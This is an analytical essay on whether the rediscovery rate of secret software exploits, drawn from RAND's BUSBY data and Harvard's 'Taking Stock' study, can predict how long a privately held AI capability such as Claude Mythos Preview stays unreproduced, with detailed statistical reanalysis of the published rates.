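# Does the rediscovery rate of secret software exploits predict how long a private AI capability stays unreproduced?

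## Why compare a secret exploit with a private AI capability?

The rediscovery rate of secret software flaws is the share that other people independently find within a given period. Governments that keep such flaws for spying and sabotage care about this rate because their advantage can end when someone else finds the same flaw. AI developers now face a similar problem. A developer may train a model with an ability it judges too dangerous to sell to everyone, hold the model back, and need to estimate how long outsiders will take to build an equivalent. Developers have few past cases to go on, whereas researchers have studied fourteen years of records on secret exploits. Developers might therefore use the exploit rate as a substitute, but it needs to be tested before anyone relies on it for planning.

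### Flaws, exploits and stockpiles

All large programs contain mistakes, or bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and a tenth to a hundredth of that after thorough review. Many bugs only make a program misbehave. A bug that weakens the security of a system is a vulnerability, and an exploit is a working program that uses one or more vulnerabilities to break into a system or control it. An attempt to turn a vulnerability into an exploit can fail. For example, a researcher may find a place where too much data would overflow the memory set aside for it, then discover that no route through the program lets an attacker send data there.

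When a software maker learns of a vulnerability, it normally writes a correction to the code, called a patch. Users who install the patch are safe from exploits that depend on that flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no publicly released fix (the name refers to the number of days the maker has known about it). Much hacking, perhaps most, relies on older flaws in software that victims have not updated, but zero-days are useful against targets who install every patch. The most famous case is Stuxnet, a program that attacked Iran's nuclear program using four zero-days in Microsoft software.

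A stockpile is a set of zero-day exploits kept secret by one holder, such as an intelligence agency, a defense contractor or a private firm that supplies them. It can shrink without a theft or a leak, because copies of the flawed software are widely available and anyone with the skill can study them. Independent rediscovery, which RAND calls a collision, happens when a second party finds the same flaw without help from the first. Ablon and Bogart use a separate term, "close collision", for two researchers finding different flaws in the same part of the code.

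The standard example of rediscovery is Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library that millions of websites relied on. The flaw had been in the code for years. According to *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), Neel Mehta of Google and a second group of researchers then found it within a few days of each other.

If the second finder reports the flaw, the maker patches it and the first holder's exploit gradually stops working. If the second finder keeps quiet, both parties can exploit the flaw, and neither may know about the other. Outsiders can use public records to count the rediscoveries that are reported, but they mostly cannot count the secret ones, which worry governments more.

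### Why governments wanted a rate

A government that finds a zero-day can tell the software maker or keep the flaw for its own operations. Keeping it leaves the government's own citizens exposed, since they run the same software. In the United States, agencies submit newly discovered flaws that are not yet public to an interagency procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where officials decide whether to disclose or keep each one. In a statement, the first Trump White House described the difficulty as a conflict between the wish to publicize every flaw the government discovers and the wish to preserve some means of acting against very capable adversaries.

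The public learned of the process in 2014, after allegations that the National Security Agency had known about Heartbleed and said nothing. The agency denied it. Daniel (2014), the president's cybersecurity coordinator, then published *Heartbleed*, a post on the White House website listing nine things he wanted to know before an agency withheld a flaw even temporarily. Most concern the harm the flaw could do or the intelligence it could bring in, but one requires a forecast of how likely someone else is to discover the flaw.

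Whether to keep a flaw secret depends a good deal on how soon someone else will find it. If nobody else ever will, keeping it secret does the public little harm, however bad the flaw is. If a criminal group will find it next month, a month's intelligence has to outweigh the damage that follows. *Taking Stock*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, likewise describes the decision to disclose as depending in part on the chance that another party finds the flaw and misuses it.

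Ablon and Bogart imagine two adversaries, Blue and Red, who each stockpile exploits. If Blue discloses a flaw that both sides hold, both lose an exploit, but Blue's own computers become safer. If Blue discloses a flaw that only Blue holds, Red keeps its whole stockpile and can patch the flaw. Blue therefore has more reason to disclose flaws, rather than keep them secret, the more the two stockpiles overlap. Nobody in the public debate could see either side's stockpile, and according to Ablon and Bogart, no earlier public research had used data on real, current zero-days. They obtained the records of a private research group and found that outsiders had discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a stockpile after a year.

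Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, took that number as a sign that the process might be working properly even if it led to hardly any disclosure. He also noted that a rediscovery rate counts reinvention but not theft, a gap that matters for AI too. By 2017, outsiders had already obtained American agencies' hacking tools more than once.

In *After the Flood*, Daniel and Jason Healey (2026) argue that a coming surge of AI-discovered vulnerabilities demands changes to the process Daniel once defended. A rediscovery rate from 2002 to 2016 may therefore be out of date even for exploits.

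### A capability held back

An AI model is, in practical terms, a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, whose values are set by training. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file on computers it controls and lets customers send requests, which it can monitor, refuse or cut off. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer has published, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer cannot take it back.

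People who modify an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, calls this the easiest argument for those who want tighter security, and expects them to raise other arguments against closed models. Customers might try to distill a closed model, which means training their own model on its outputs, or find a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. Someone might also steal the model file.

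A private capability is something an AI system can do that its developer does not make generally available. Most closed models are not private in this sense, because any paying customer can use them. The clearest recent example of a private capability dates from April 7, 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to release the model generally. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits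 for the work.

The evidence that this was a real jump comes mainly from Anthropic's own tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Mythos Preview and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, tried to turn vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the vulnerabilities, and Mozilla had since patched them. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partway in 29 further attempts. The test left out some of the browser's defenses, including the "sandbox" that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not by themselves give access to an ordinary user's machine. The gap between the two models is still very large. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*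 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later cited this skill as one of the main reasons for the restricted release.

People outside Anthropic have mostly agreed that Mythos was strong but disagreed about how exceptional it was. ProPublica reporters, in a story that Techdirt republished in August 2026, described a Microsoft meeting in May at which an engineer asked whether Mythos lived up to the hype. A manager said yes. In April alone, the model had found 90 critical and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Fable is another Anthropic model), Stamos, a security expert, called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs but "not the unbeatable cyber God" of its reputation. If he is right, competitors were less far behind than the publicity suggested.

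Anthropic's announcement said it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the restriction was meant to let defenders start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available. At the time, more than 99 percent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anthropic's position was close to that of an official deciding whether to withhold a zero-day temporarily. The value of the delay depends on its length, which Anthropic did not quantify.

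Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Every major developer is working on these areas, so a competitor could plausibly develop the same ability without aiming for it or learning anything from Anthropic.

### A question that can be tested

The quantity to compare is the hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that something still secret is found or reproduced. If outsiders reproduced private AI capabilities at the rate they find secret exploits, about 6 percent a year, a capability would typically stay private for many years. A record of AI capabilities that outsiders matched within months would be strong evidence against using the exploit rate as a guide.

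A meaningful test has to specify the reproduction delay's starting date, the level of ability to be reproduced and the kind of outsider reproducing it. The starting date should be the day the first developer has the capability, which is earlier than the announcement. Anthropic said on April 7 that many of its partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The level of ability matters because hacking involves several skills. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them unaided, so a competitor might match Mythos Preview at finding vulnerabilities long before matching it at exploiting them.

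Reproducing Mythos Preview's capability means having another system that finds and exploits flaws of similar difficulty about as well, even if the flaws themselves are different. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another researcher who found that flaw independently would have rediscovered it without reproducing the capability. It also isn't reproduction when the developer relaxes its own restriction, as Anthropic has done in steps. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to the original 50 or so, which had by then found more than 10,000 serious flaws (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it opened a program with three tiers of access, through which qualifying security professionals can use its most capable models, including a successor called Claude Mythos 5.1.

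Reproduction is also a looser standard than rediscovery. A second party rediscovers a flaw only if it finds the flaw without help from the first. An outsider reproduces a capability by reaching the same level by any route, including distillation or a stolen file. Other things being equal, this should make the delay shorter for AI capabilities than for exploits.

The last thing to specify is the kind of outsider. Saying that a lead "lasts six months" is most misleading when it leaves this out, because three events could each end the period in which a capability is private, and they can happen at very different times.

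One possibility is that another closed lab matches the capability. The second lab can also restrict access, so the public may notice nothing, but the first lab no longer decides alone who gets the capability. If the second lab sells it to all customers, the first lab's caution adds little further delay. If the second lab answers to a hostile government, the delay that matters most to national security has ended, even if nobody else can use either model.

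Reproduction can also mean that an open-weight model matches the private capability. From then on, no company can monitor the model's users or withdraw access, and safeguards last only until someone trains them out. Most people mean this when they say a capability has "spread". The largest models still need expensive hardware to run, which limits who can use them.

The last is that anyone can use the capability cheaply. The limits are money and skill. Carlini and colleagues put the cost of about a thousand runs searching OpenBSD at under $20,000. One especially intricate Linux exploit took the model less than a day and cost less than $2,000. Such sums are negligible for a state but might matter to a petty criminal. Skill seems to be the weaker barrier, since Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning.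 Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, reported in August that researchers were growing more worried about cheaper, more efficient models while the most powerful ones got the headlines.

These events could happen in a different order. A closed lab could sell a small, cheap model with the same skill before any open-weight model has it, or an open-weight model could match the skill but cost more to run than most people can afford. The exploit figure doesn't separate such stages, because it records that somebody found a flaw and disclosed it, and disclosure makes the knowledge available to everyone at once. A rival lab may have an AI capability long before a petty criminal does, so a forecast of the delay has to specify which of them it is about.

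## What did RAND measure, and what does 5.7 percent a year mean?

In a typical year, outsiders found 5.7 percent of the flaws behind a stock of secret exploits, some new and some many years old. Readers have often taken this figure for the chance that outsiders will find a given secret flaw within a year. In the same data, that chance is more than twice as high, and it is higher still in the first year after a flaw's discovery.

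### The records

The records come from a research group that Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to keep it anonymous. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so its exploits are a reasonable stand-in for those a capable state might hold. The records cover 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. These exploits affect the products of 64 vendors, with Microsoft (55 exploits) and Linux (39) the most common. Another 20 to 30 exploits are missing because they were too sensitive to share.

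Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation. For each exploit, they looked for a "birth" date, when a researcher found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting, and a "death" date, when an outsider disclosed it. They searched the web and public vulnerability databases for disclosures, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. Any public mention counted, even a mailing-list post by someone who thought the flaw was an ordinary bug. An exploit that chains several flaws was counted as dead as soon as an outsider disclosed one of them, so the lifetimes are those of exploits, and a single flaw may last longer.

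On March 1, 2016, the cut-off date, the exploits stood as follows.

| Status | Exploits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | Publicly unknown, in software its maker still maintains |
| Immortal | 13 | Publicly unknown, in software its maker has abandoned, so no patch will come |
| Security patch | 69 | An outsider found the flaw, and a patch or security notice followed |
| Publicly shared | 6 | An outsider discussed the flaw in public, with no security notice |
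| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself |
| Code refactor | 21 | A rewrite removed the flaw from current versions, probably without anyone noticing it |
| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts could not settle the status |

The study's figure of about 40 percent for the whole fourteen years counts all the flaws that had become public, 83 of 207. BUSBY gave away eight of these, sometimes because it expected someone else to find the flaw soon and sometimes for teaching or marketing. Outsiders disclosed the other 75, or 36 percent of the 207.

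The 40 percent collision rate was measured at one point in time, across exploits of many different ages. BUSBY found most of these flaws in 2008 or later, so outsiders had had about eight years at most to find those, and often much less. CyberScoop's report that the rate was "still only 40 percent" after 14 years therefore understates how quickly outsiders find the same flaws.

### Flushing the stockpile

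An agency with a stockpile of exploits would presumably check it at regular intervals and discard any that had become public. Ablon and Bogart reconstructed what BUSBY would have seen if it had done this once a year. For each 365-day window, they added the newly found flaws to the stock, calculated the percentage of exploits in the stock that had died by the end of the window, removed those, and carried the rest into the next window. Their collision rate is the median of these percentages.

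For 365-day windows, the median is 5.76 percent, which RAND shortens to 5.7. The standard deviation is 6.79 percentage points, larger than the median, so the rate varied widely from year to year. In the study's yearly breakdown, the share that died ranges from under 1 percent in the last window to about 23 percent in an early one, when the stock was still small.

Shorter windows produce a lower annual rate from the same disclosures. With 90-day windows the median falls to 0.87 percent, which compounds over four windows to about 3.5 percent a year instead of 5.76. With 30-day windows the median is zero, because in most months nobody disclosed any of BUSBY's flaws. As the windows get shorter, a smaller share of them contain disclosures, and the median doesn't reflect how high the rate was in the worst windows.

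The 90-day figure is close to useless as a forecast. The stock in each window contained exploits of every age, so the figure does not measure the risk for new ones specifically. Clary nevertheless described it as the risk for "the first ninety days".

### How long one exploit lasts

The study's second method follows each exploit from its birth. Ablon and Bogart kept only the 127 exploits that had a recorded birth date and were either living or disclosed by outsiders. Of these, 63 had died by the cut-off and 64 were still secret.

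The 64 survivors make it hard to calculate an average lifetime. If an exploit had been secret for four years when the study ended, its full life is at least four years, but its exact length is unknown. Leaving out such exploits, or treating them as if they died on the cut-off date, would bias the average toward short lives. Statisticians call these observations censored. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who outlive a trial, and they have standard methods for handling it.

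One of these is the Kaplan-Meier curve, which estimates the share of exploits still secret at each age. It uses each exploit for as long as the observation lasted and no longer. The formula is

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages at death up to t

where nᵢ is the number of exploits still secret and under observation just before a given age, and dᵢ is the number that die at that age. An exploit that BUSBY found two years before the cut-off counts toward n for its first two years and then drops out, without counting as a death. The method assumes that exploits which drop out would have fared about as well as those that remain.

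Ablon and Bogart also give a life table, which does nearly the same calculation in steps of one year.

| Year of life | Secret at start | Disclosed by outsiders | Observation ended | Still secret at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 26 | 5 | 79% |
| 2 | 96 | 10 | 7 | 71% |
| 3 | 79 | 8 | 9 | 63% |
| 4 | 62 | 5 | 7 | 58% |
| 5 | 50 | 6 | 10 | 50% |
| 6 | 34 | 3 | 10 | 45% |
| 7 | 21 | 1 | 3 | 42% |
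| 8 | 17 | 3 | 7 | 33% |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 33% |
| 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

In the first year, the five exploits whose observation ended partway count as half each, which leaves 124.5 at risk. Twenty-six deaths among 124.5 is 21 percent, so 79 percent survive. In the second year, 10 deaths among 92.5 is 11 percent, so 89 percent of the remaining 79 percent, or about 71 percent of the total, survive both years.

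The Kaplan-Meier curve falls to one half at 5.07 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter of the exploits are dead by 1.51 years and three quarters by 9.53 years. The 9.53-year figure rests on very little data, because only three exploits were still under observation at age nine, and one death among them lowered the curve from 33 to 20 percent.

The mean life is the area under the survival curve, but this curve stops well above zero because so many exploits were still secret. To complete it, Ablon and Bogart assumed a constant hazard, meaning that an exploit's risk of dying in the next moment does not depend on its age. If the hazard is h, the share surviving to time t is exp(−ht) and the mean life is 1/h. They estimated h at 0.145 per year (0.113 to 0.186), in effect dividing the 63 deaths by about 434 years of combined observation. This gives a mean life of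 6.9 years (5.39 to 8.84).

The interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years expresses uncertainty about the average lifespan of an exploit. The authors sometimes mistakenly describe it as the range in which any given exploit's lifespan will probably fall, but their own survival curve shows that a quarter of exploits last less than about a year and a half.

Besides a constant hazard, Ablon and Bogart tried two models in which the hazard changes with age. All three fitted the data acceptably, and they chose the constant hazard because it was the simplest and they saw no strong evidence that the hazard was higher at any particular age. But all three models overestimate survival in the first two years. Their life table implies a risk of about 21 percent in the first year and an average of about 11 percent a year after that, though they do not calculate these figures themselves. A mixture of easy and hard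 flaws would produce this pattern even if each flaw's hazard never changed, because outsiders would find the easy ones first.

### Two results that do not fit together

RAND's two headline findings, the 6.9-year life and the low collision rate, are not consistent. CyberScoop presented the first as partly a consequence of the second, which is a natural reading. Ablon and Bogart do not reconcile the two findings, and the arithmetic here is not theirs.

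If the mean life is 6.9 years and the hazard is constant, the chance that an exploit dies within a year is

1 − exp(−1/6.9) ≈ 0.135

or 13.5 percent, about 2.3 times the headline rate. The ends of the confidence interval for the hazard give 10.7 and 17.0 percent, so sampling error in the survival estimate doesn't close the gap. Working in the other direction, a stock that really lost 5.76 percent of its exploits every year would have a mean life of about 17 years.

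Most of the gap comes from the denominators. The survival analysis includes only exploits that were living or that outsiders had disclosed. The flushing calculation uses 192 exploits and divides each year's deaths by the whole stock, including immortal, refactored and uncertain exploits. Those three groups made up roughly 45 percent of the stock in a typical year. Because they are not classed as "dead", they count in every year's denominator but not its numerator. In a typical year, about 47.7 percent of the stock was living and 5.8 percent died. Counting only those two groups gives a death rate of 5.8/(5.8 + 47.7), or about 10.8 percent.

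Much of the rest comes from using the median. A few years had very high shares and many had low ones, so the median yearly share, 5.76 percent, is below the plain average of about 8 percent. With both corrections, the yearly loss is between about 11.5 and 15 percent, depending on whether each exploit or each year gets equal weight. That range includes the 13.5 percent from the survival analysis.

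Smaller differences also affect the rate. The flushing method lowers it by including flaws that BUSBY found near the end of a window in that window's stock, although outsiders had only a few weeks to find them. The method also counts a flaw as a death when BUSBY itself disclosed it, which raises the rate.

The manager of a stock like BUSBY's, including its dead weight, could expect outsiders to expose about 6 percent of it in a typical year. Someone who has just found a flaw in software that people still maintain faces a risk closer to 21 percent in the first year. For an exploit of unknown age, 13.5 percent is the better single figure.

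Even so, 13.5 percent is probably somewhat too high. The survival analysis leaves out the immortal and refactored exploits, although outsiders could have found those flaws before the software's maker abandoned or rewrote it, and apparently did not. A stricter analysis would have counted that time as survival, which would have lowered the hazard. Including the 20 to 30 sensitive exploits missing from the data would also have lowered it if, as seems likely, many of them still worked.

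### What a "death" leaves out

All of these rates depend on public disclosure, so a flaw that a rival found and kept secret is counted as living. Ablon and Bogart wanted to compare BUSBY's stock with a rival's, but could not get one. They used public discoveries as a baseline for what a rival might have found, and called this a weak assumption.

Ablon and Bogart describe the result as a floor for the overlap between two secret stockpiles, but their discussion includes a reason the overlap could be lower. Two secret groups might overlap more if they study the same products with the same techniques, but less if they stop searching a product once they have a few working exploits for it. Clary adds that American agencies and their rivals have different operational needs and may therefore look for flaws in very different places. One research team told Ablon and Bogart that others rediscover its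 finds less than once a year, but a team can only know about the discoveries that come to light.

It is also uncertain whether every death was an independent rediscovery. RAND had no data on how outsiders found the flaws. The exploit developers it interviewed mostly blamed code changes for their losses and, less often, other researchers auditing the code. None thought a customer's use of an exploit had given it away, but developers seldom learn what their customers do. If a software maker caught an attack and patched the flaw, these records would look the same as if it had found the flaw by itself.

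Deaths can also come in clusters. When one flaw becomes public, other researchers rush to examine the same part of the code. After Stuxnet was found to have exploited a flaw in font handling, so many people looked for similar flaws that they nearly eliminated the class. Twenty-four of BUSBY's exploits relied on a flaw very close to a disclosed one, and security patches had killed 13 of them by the cut-off. Sixty-three deaths that partly cause one another carry less information than 63 independent ones, so the published intervals are probably too narrow.

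The 5.7 percent figure also depends on a single source. Clary called the dataset small and potentially idiosyncratic, and studies of public records have produced yearly rates from about 3 to 22 percent. Better private data have been slow to appear. In later work on cyber weapons for the U.S. Marine Corps, RAND researchers collected open data on how long zero-day exploits last. They reported problems with both the number and the fidelity of their sources.

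Ablon and Bogart compared how long exploits lasted by type of flaw, platform, openness of the source code and class of attack, and found no statistically significant differences. Such differences would have helped an official decide which flaws to keep. Exploits for open-source software had a mean life of 6.5 years, compared with 6.9 years for closed-source software.

Class of attack came closest to predicting how long an exploit lasted. Exploits that work remotely, or that need the victim to do something such as open a file, had mean lives of a little over five years, against 7.6 for those that require prior access to the machine. When the authors compared the remote and victim-assisted exploits with all the others, the difference had a p-value of 0.068, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. They chose that grouping after looking at the curves, so it is a hypothesis that still needs testing.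 The authors acknowledge that, with 63 deaths spread over as many as eight categories, the study could easily have missed real differences. A former manager of exploit developers suggested to them that flaws are most likely to last in areas other researchers have already searched thoroughly.

The data are no clearer about change over time, and neither of Ablon and Bogart's two statements about it can support a claim about a trend. In their summary, they write that outsiders found flaws from after 2008 faster than earlier ones. In the analysis chapter, they write that a number of exploits from 2008 onward lived longer than earlier ones, and they offer several explanations that they label as speculation.

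### Much shorter lives, and what a low overlap means

In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, head of the zero-day seller Exodus Intelligence, gave a much shorter average shelf life than RAND did. He put it closer to one year, with a range of one month to three years. If the chance of loss stayed constant over time, an average life of one year would mean losing about 63 percent of exploits a year, more than ten times RAND's 5.7 percent.

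Brown was drawing on experience rather than data, and he may have defined shelf life differently. For a seller, it presumably also ends when a rewrite of the program happens to remove the flaw, and the survival analysis excludes those cases. He also said that patching and disclosure had become much more common in the previous five years or so, whereas BUSBY's records go back to 2002. But his maximum looks too low. According to Ablon and Bogart, Exodus changed its disclosure policy in 2016 after discovering that some zero-days had gone undetected for four years.

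BUSBY had bought nine of its exploits from outside researchers, and seven of those died, at an average age of about 1.4 years. Ablon and Bogart suggest that this may be a reason to develop exploits in-house. But the 1.4-year average covers only exploits that had died, while the 6.9-year figure also accounts for those still alive, so comparing the two figures exaggerates the difference.

Sellers don't necessarily mind if a flaw is short-lived. One exploit team told RAND's researchers that it would prefer its flaws to last only 18 months, so that customers would come back for new ones, and that customers were content with 12 months.

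Other practitioners found the headline rate believable. In *Some notes on the RAND 0day report* (2017), Errata Security called the statistics "about right" and put the chance that somebody else discovers an exploit at 5 percent, without naming a period. People who knew the market well therefore disagreed by roughly a factor of ten, and none of them published records that could show who was right.

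If the overlap really is low, Ablon and Bogart see two possible explanations, which could both be true. Exploitable flaws may be so plentiful that two groups searching the same program seldom find the same one. Disclosing a flaw would then protect the public only modestly, since an attacker could use another. Or flaws may be so hard to find that few people ever will, in which case keeping one secret adds little danger to the public. Either explanation would be a reason to keep flaws secret, although Ablon and Bogart add that some people would find any chance of rediscovery too high when the damage could be severe. BUSBY's records can't show which explanation is right, because they include neither the total number of flaws in the software nor the effort outsiders spent looking.

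The two groups may also have searched in different ways. By common estimates, people who look for flaws to report them outnumber those who build exploits for private use by at least ten to one. But many of them use fuzzers, programs that feed software large amounts of unusual input to make it crash, and fuzzers mostly find flaws near the surface. In one experiment that Ablon and Bogart cite, fuzzers found less than 2 percent of the bugs that researchers had planted in a product. Some private groups take pride in reading code by hand. If that difference kept the overlap low, the 5.7 percent partly reflects how outsiders searched between 2002 and 2016, and the rate would rise if they began to search as BUSBY did.

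## Why do other studies find rates from 3 to 22 percent?

The range comes from *Taking Stock*, a Harvard team's study of four products, not from RAND's records. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, who revised the paper in October 2017, counted how often two parties reported the same flaw to the software's maintainers.

| Product | Years | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
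|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Chrome (browser) | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

RAND followed exploits that their owner kept secret, often for years, while the Harvard team followed flaws that someone had already reported and that the maker was working to fix. Comparing the Harvard team's rate for Android with RAND's 5.7 percent therefore doesn't show that phone flaws are rediscovered about four times as fast as a government's secret exploits.

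### How the team counted

When someone reports a flaw, the software's maker opens a record. If someone else reports the same flaw before the maker publishes a fix, staff mark the new report as a duplicate. After the fix is out, people mostly stop reporting the flaw because they would get hardly any credit or reward. The observation window for each flaw therefore runs from the first report to the public fix. The rediscovery rate is the share of flaws with at least one duplicate from a different party, so even the flaw in the data with 11 duplicates counts only once.

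The team kept only flaws of high or critical severity, except in OpenSSL, where it also included medium ones. For the two browsers, it used only versions meant for the general public.

Most duplicates come early. Among Chrome flaws that had a second finder within a year, 68 percent had one within a month. For Android the share is 64 percent, but that figure is less precise because the team had only the month of each report. It includes the 20 of 77 second reports that fell in the same month as the first, plus those from the following month, so some of these flaws may have waited nearly two months for a second finder.

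Rediscoveries cluster early partly because developers fix some flaws quickly, leaving little time for anyone else to find them. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied reports up to September 2022 for Firefox and for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Developers fixed about 20 percent of the flaws within five days of the first report.

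Fixes don't explain the whole pattern, because second reports also become rarer over time among flaws that haven't yet had one. For flaws in public releases of Chromium, Atefi and colleagues estimated the chance of a new report in week w at roughly 0.02 × w^(−0.60), which is 2 percent in the first week and 0.5 percent in the tenth. They infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. RAND's life table has a similar shape, with a high risk in the first year.

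Some early duplicates are probably not independent. CERT/CC, an American center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, warns that researchers talk to each other and that a casual remark about "interesting things" in a product can lead others to look there. It has also seen bounty hunters share a find before reporting it so that several of them could claim part of a larger payout.

### From a patch window to a full year

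Herr, Schneier and Morris describe their rates as the share of flaws that others find within a year. But most of the flaws were open for less than a year. If a flaw was open for two weeks, a duplicate could be recorded only during those two weeks, a limit that doesn't apply to secret exploits.

The figures from Atefi and colleagues allow a rough correction, though they do not make it themselves. In public releases of Chromium, 8.6 percent of flaws had a second finder, and the average time to a fix was 81 days. At a constant hazard, 8.6 percent in 81 days would mean about 33 percent in a year. Since the hazard actually falls, it is better to add up the weekly chances over 52 weeks:

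1 − exp(−0.02 × (1^(−0.60) + 2^(−0.60) + … + 52^(−0.60))) ≈ 0.19

That is 19 percent, and the equivalent curve for Firefox gives the same result. The published coefficients have only one significant digit, so the answer could be from about 10 to 27 percent. The curves also cover only the first thirteen weeks, so anything beyond that is extrapolated.

For comparison, RAND's life table implies a 21 percent risk in an exploit's first year. When both figures cover new flaws over a full year, the two datasets may differ much less than their headline rates do. The match could still be a coincidence. Public bug trackers contain only flaws that someone found and reported, so similar people are more likely than usual to find them too. A stockpile may consist largely of flaws that such people miss.

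There is one small direct check on a state's own collection. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the National Security Agency, and someone else had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the leak. *Taking Stock* reports this as a rediscovery rate of 20 percent but advises skepticism, because nobody outside the agency knows what share of its stock the five flaws represent.

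### A dispute over duplicates

The first version of the Harvard paper, from July 2017, reported higher rates. Schneier (2017) quoted its main finding in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, that 15 to 20 percent of more than 4,300 flaws had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

Dave Aitel, a security researcher, reviewed the 468 Chrome records that the team had counted as rediscoveries. He objected that staff merge records for many reasons, so a merger does not show that a second person found the flaw. Google's ClusterFuzz, a collection of fuzzers, files a report when the browser crashes, and one flaw can cause many different crashes and so many reports. Aitel thought that only about 45 of the 468 were genuine, which would make Chrome's rate 1.3 percent. His test was strict, since he accepted only flaws with a number in the standard public catalog.

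Herr and Schneier (2017) admitted the error within weeks, in *What You See Is What You Get*. Many of the duplicates had come from ClusterFuzz, or from one person reporting the same flaw repeatedly. When they first checked the Chrome data by hand, they found a rate of 6 to 9 percent, depending on the time allowed for rediscovery. After a fuller review, they reported 10.8 percent in the October version. The Firefox rate fell from 17.1 to 14.0 percent, and the Android data did not change.

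They also withdrew a claim about the National Security Agency. The original abstract had suggested that up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the government had kept secret and others then found. The team had calculated this by applying its own rediscovery rate to an outside estimate of the agency's stock, 50 to 250 flaws, and assuming that half of the rediscoveries would do no harm. Herr and Schneier called this a thought experiment that they should not have presented as a finding.

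Within a few months, analyses of largely the same Chrome records produced rates of about 1 percent, 6 to 9 percent, 11 percent and 14 percent. They covered the same browser and the same people searching it for flaws, and differed only in how they defined a duplicate and which releases they included.

The revised paper still counts a flaw as rediscovered if ClusterFuzz and an outsider both find it, on the grounds that attackers can run similar tools. That is reasonable for a study of how exposed a flaw is, but it makes the rate depend on how much automated testing the software's maker does.

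### What the records miss

OpenSSL's 3.5 percent, the bottom of the range, is the least reliable number in the table. Its database lists only Neel Mehta as having found Heartbleed, so it omits the best-known rediscovery. Including it would raise the count from two to three and the rate to 5.3 percent. Even without that correction, two cases out of 57 give a 95 percent confidence interval from under 1 percent to about 12 percent, which includes Chrome's rate. There is little reason to think OpenSSL's flaws are harder to find.

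*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) responded to an argument that flaws are rediscovered too rarely for finding and fixing them to do the public much good. Ozment found 182 flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited somebody. He used public reports and emails to check whether people who shared credit for a flaw had found it independently. They had in 14 cases, a rate of 7.7 percent. Including another 106 flaws that had no credited finder would lower the rate to 4.9 percent.

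Later writers cite different rediscovery rates from *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013). The paper mainly examined whether the bounties for Chrome and Firefox were good value compared with hiring security researchers, and rediscovery was a side issue. CERT/CC takes from it a count of 15 rediscoveries among 668 Chrome flaws, or 2.25 percent, while *Taking Stock* cites it for an average of 4.6 percent.

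A software maker can also change how it credits the people who find flaws from one year to the next. The firm Risk Based Security, whose analysis Flashpoint now publishes, built a trial dataset from Microsoft's credits to show how easily such data mislead. Microsoft changed the format of its credits several times, and from 2016 it no longer listed the separate finders of a flaw together. One flaw had nine finders. For another, Microsoft credited the same researcher twice, through two bounty programs. A trend in these data could therefore come from changes in how Microsoft lists credits as much as from changes in how often researchers find the same flaw.

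### Time to be found

The rediscovery rate depends a good deal on how long others have to find a flaw before it is fixed. According to Ozment, Microsoft usually fixed a flaw in less than three months and seldom took more than seven. When a fix took much longer, others had time to find the same flaw. One flaw was reported again about fifteen months after the first report, and another after roughly two years.

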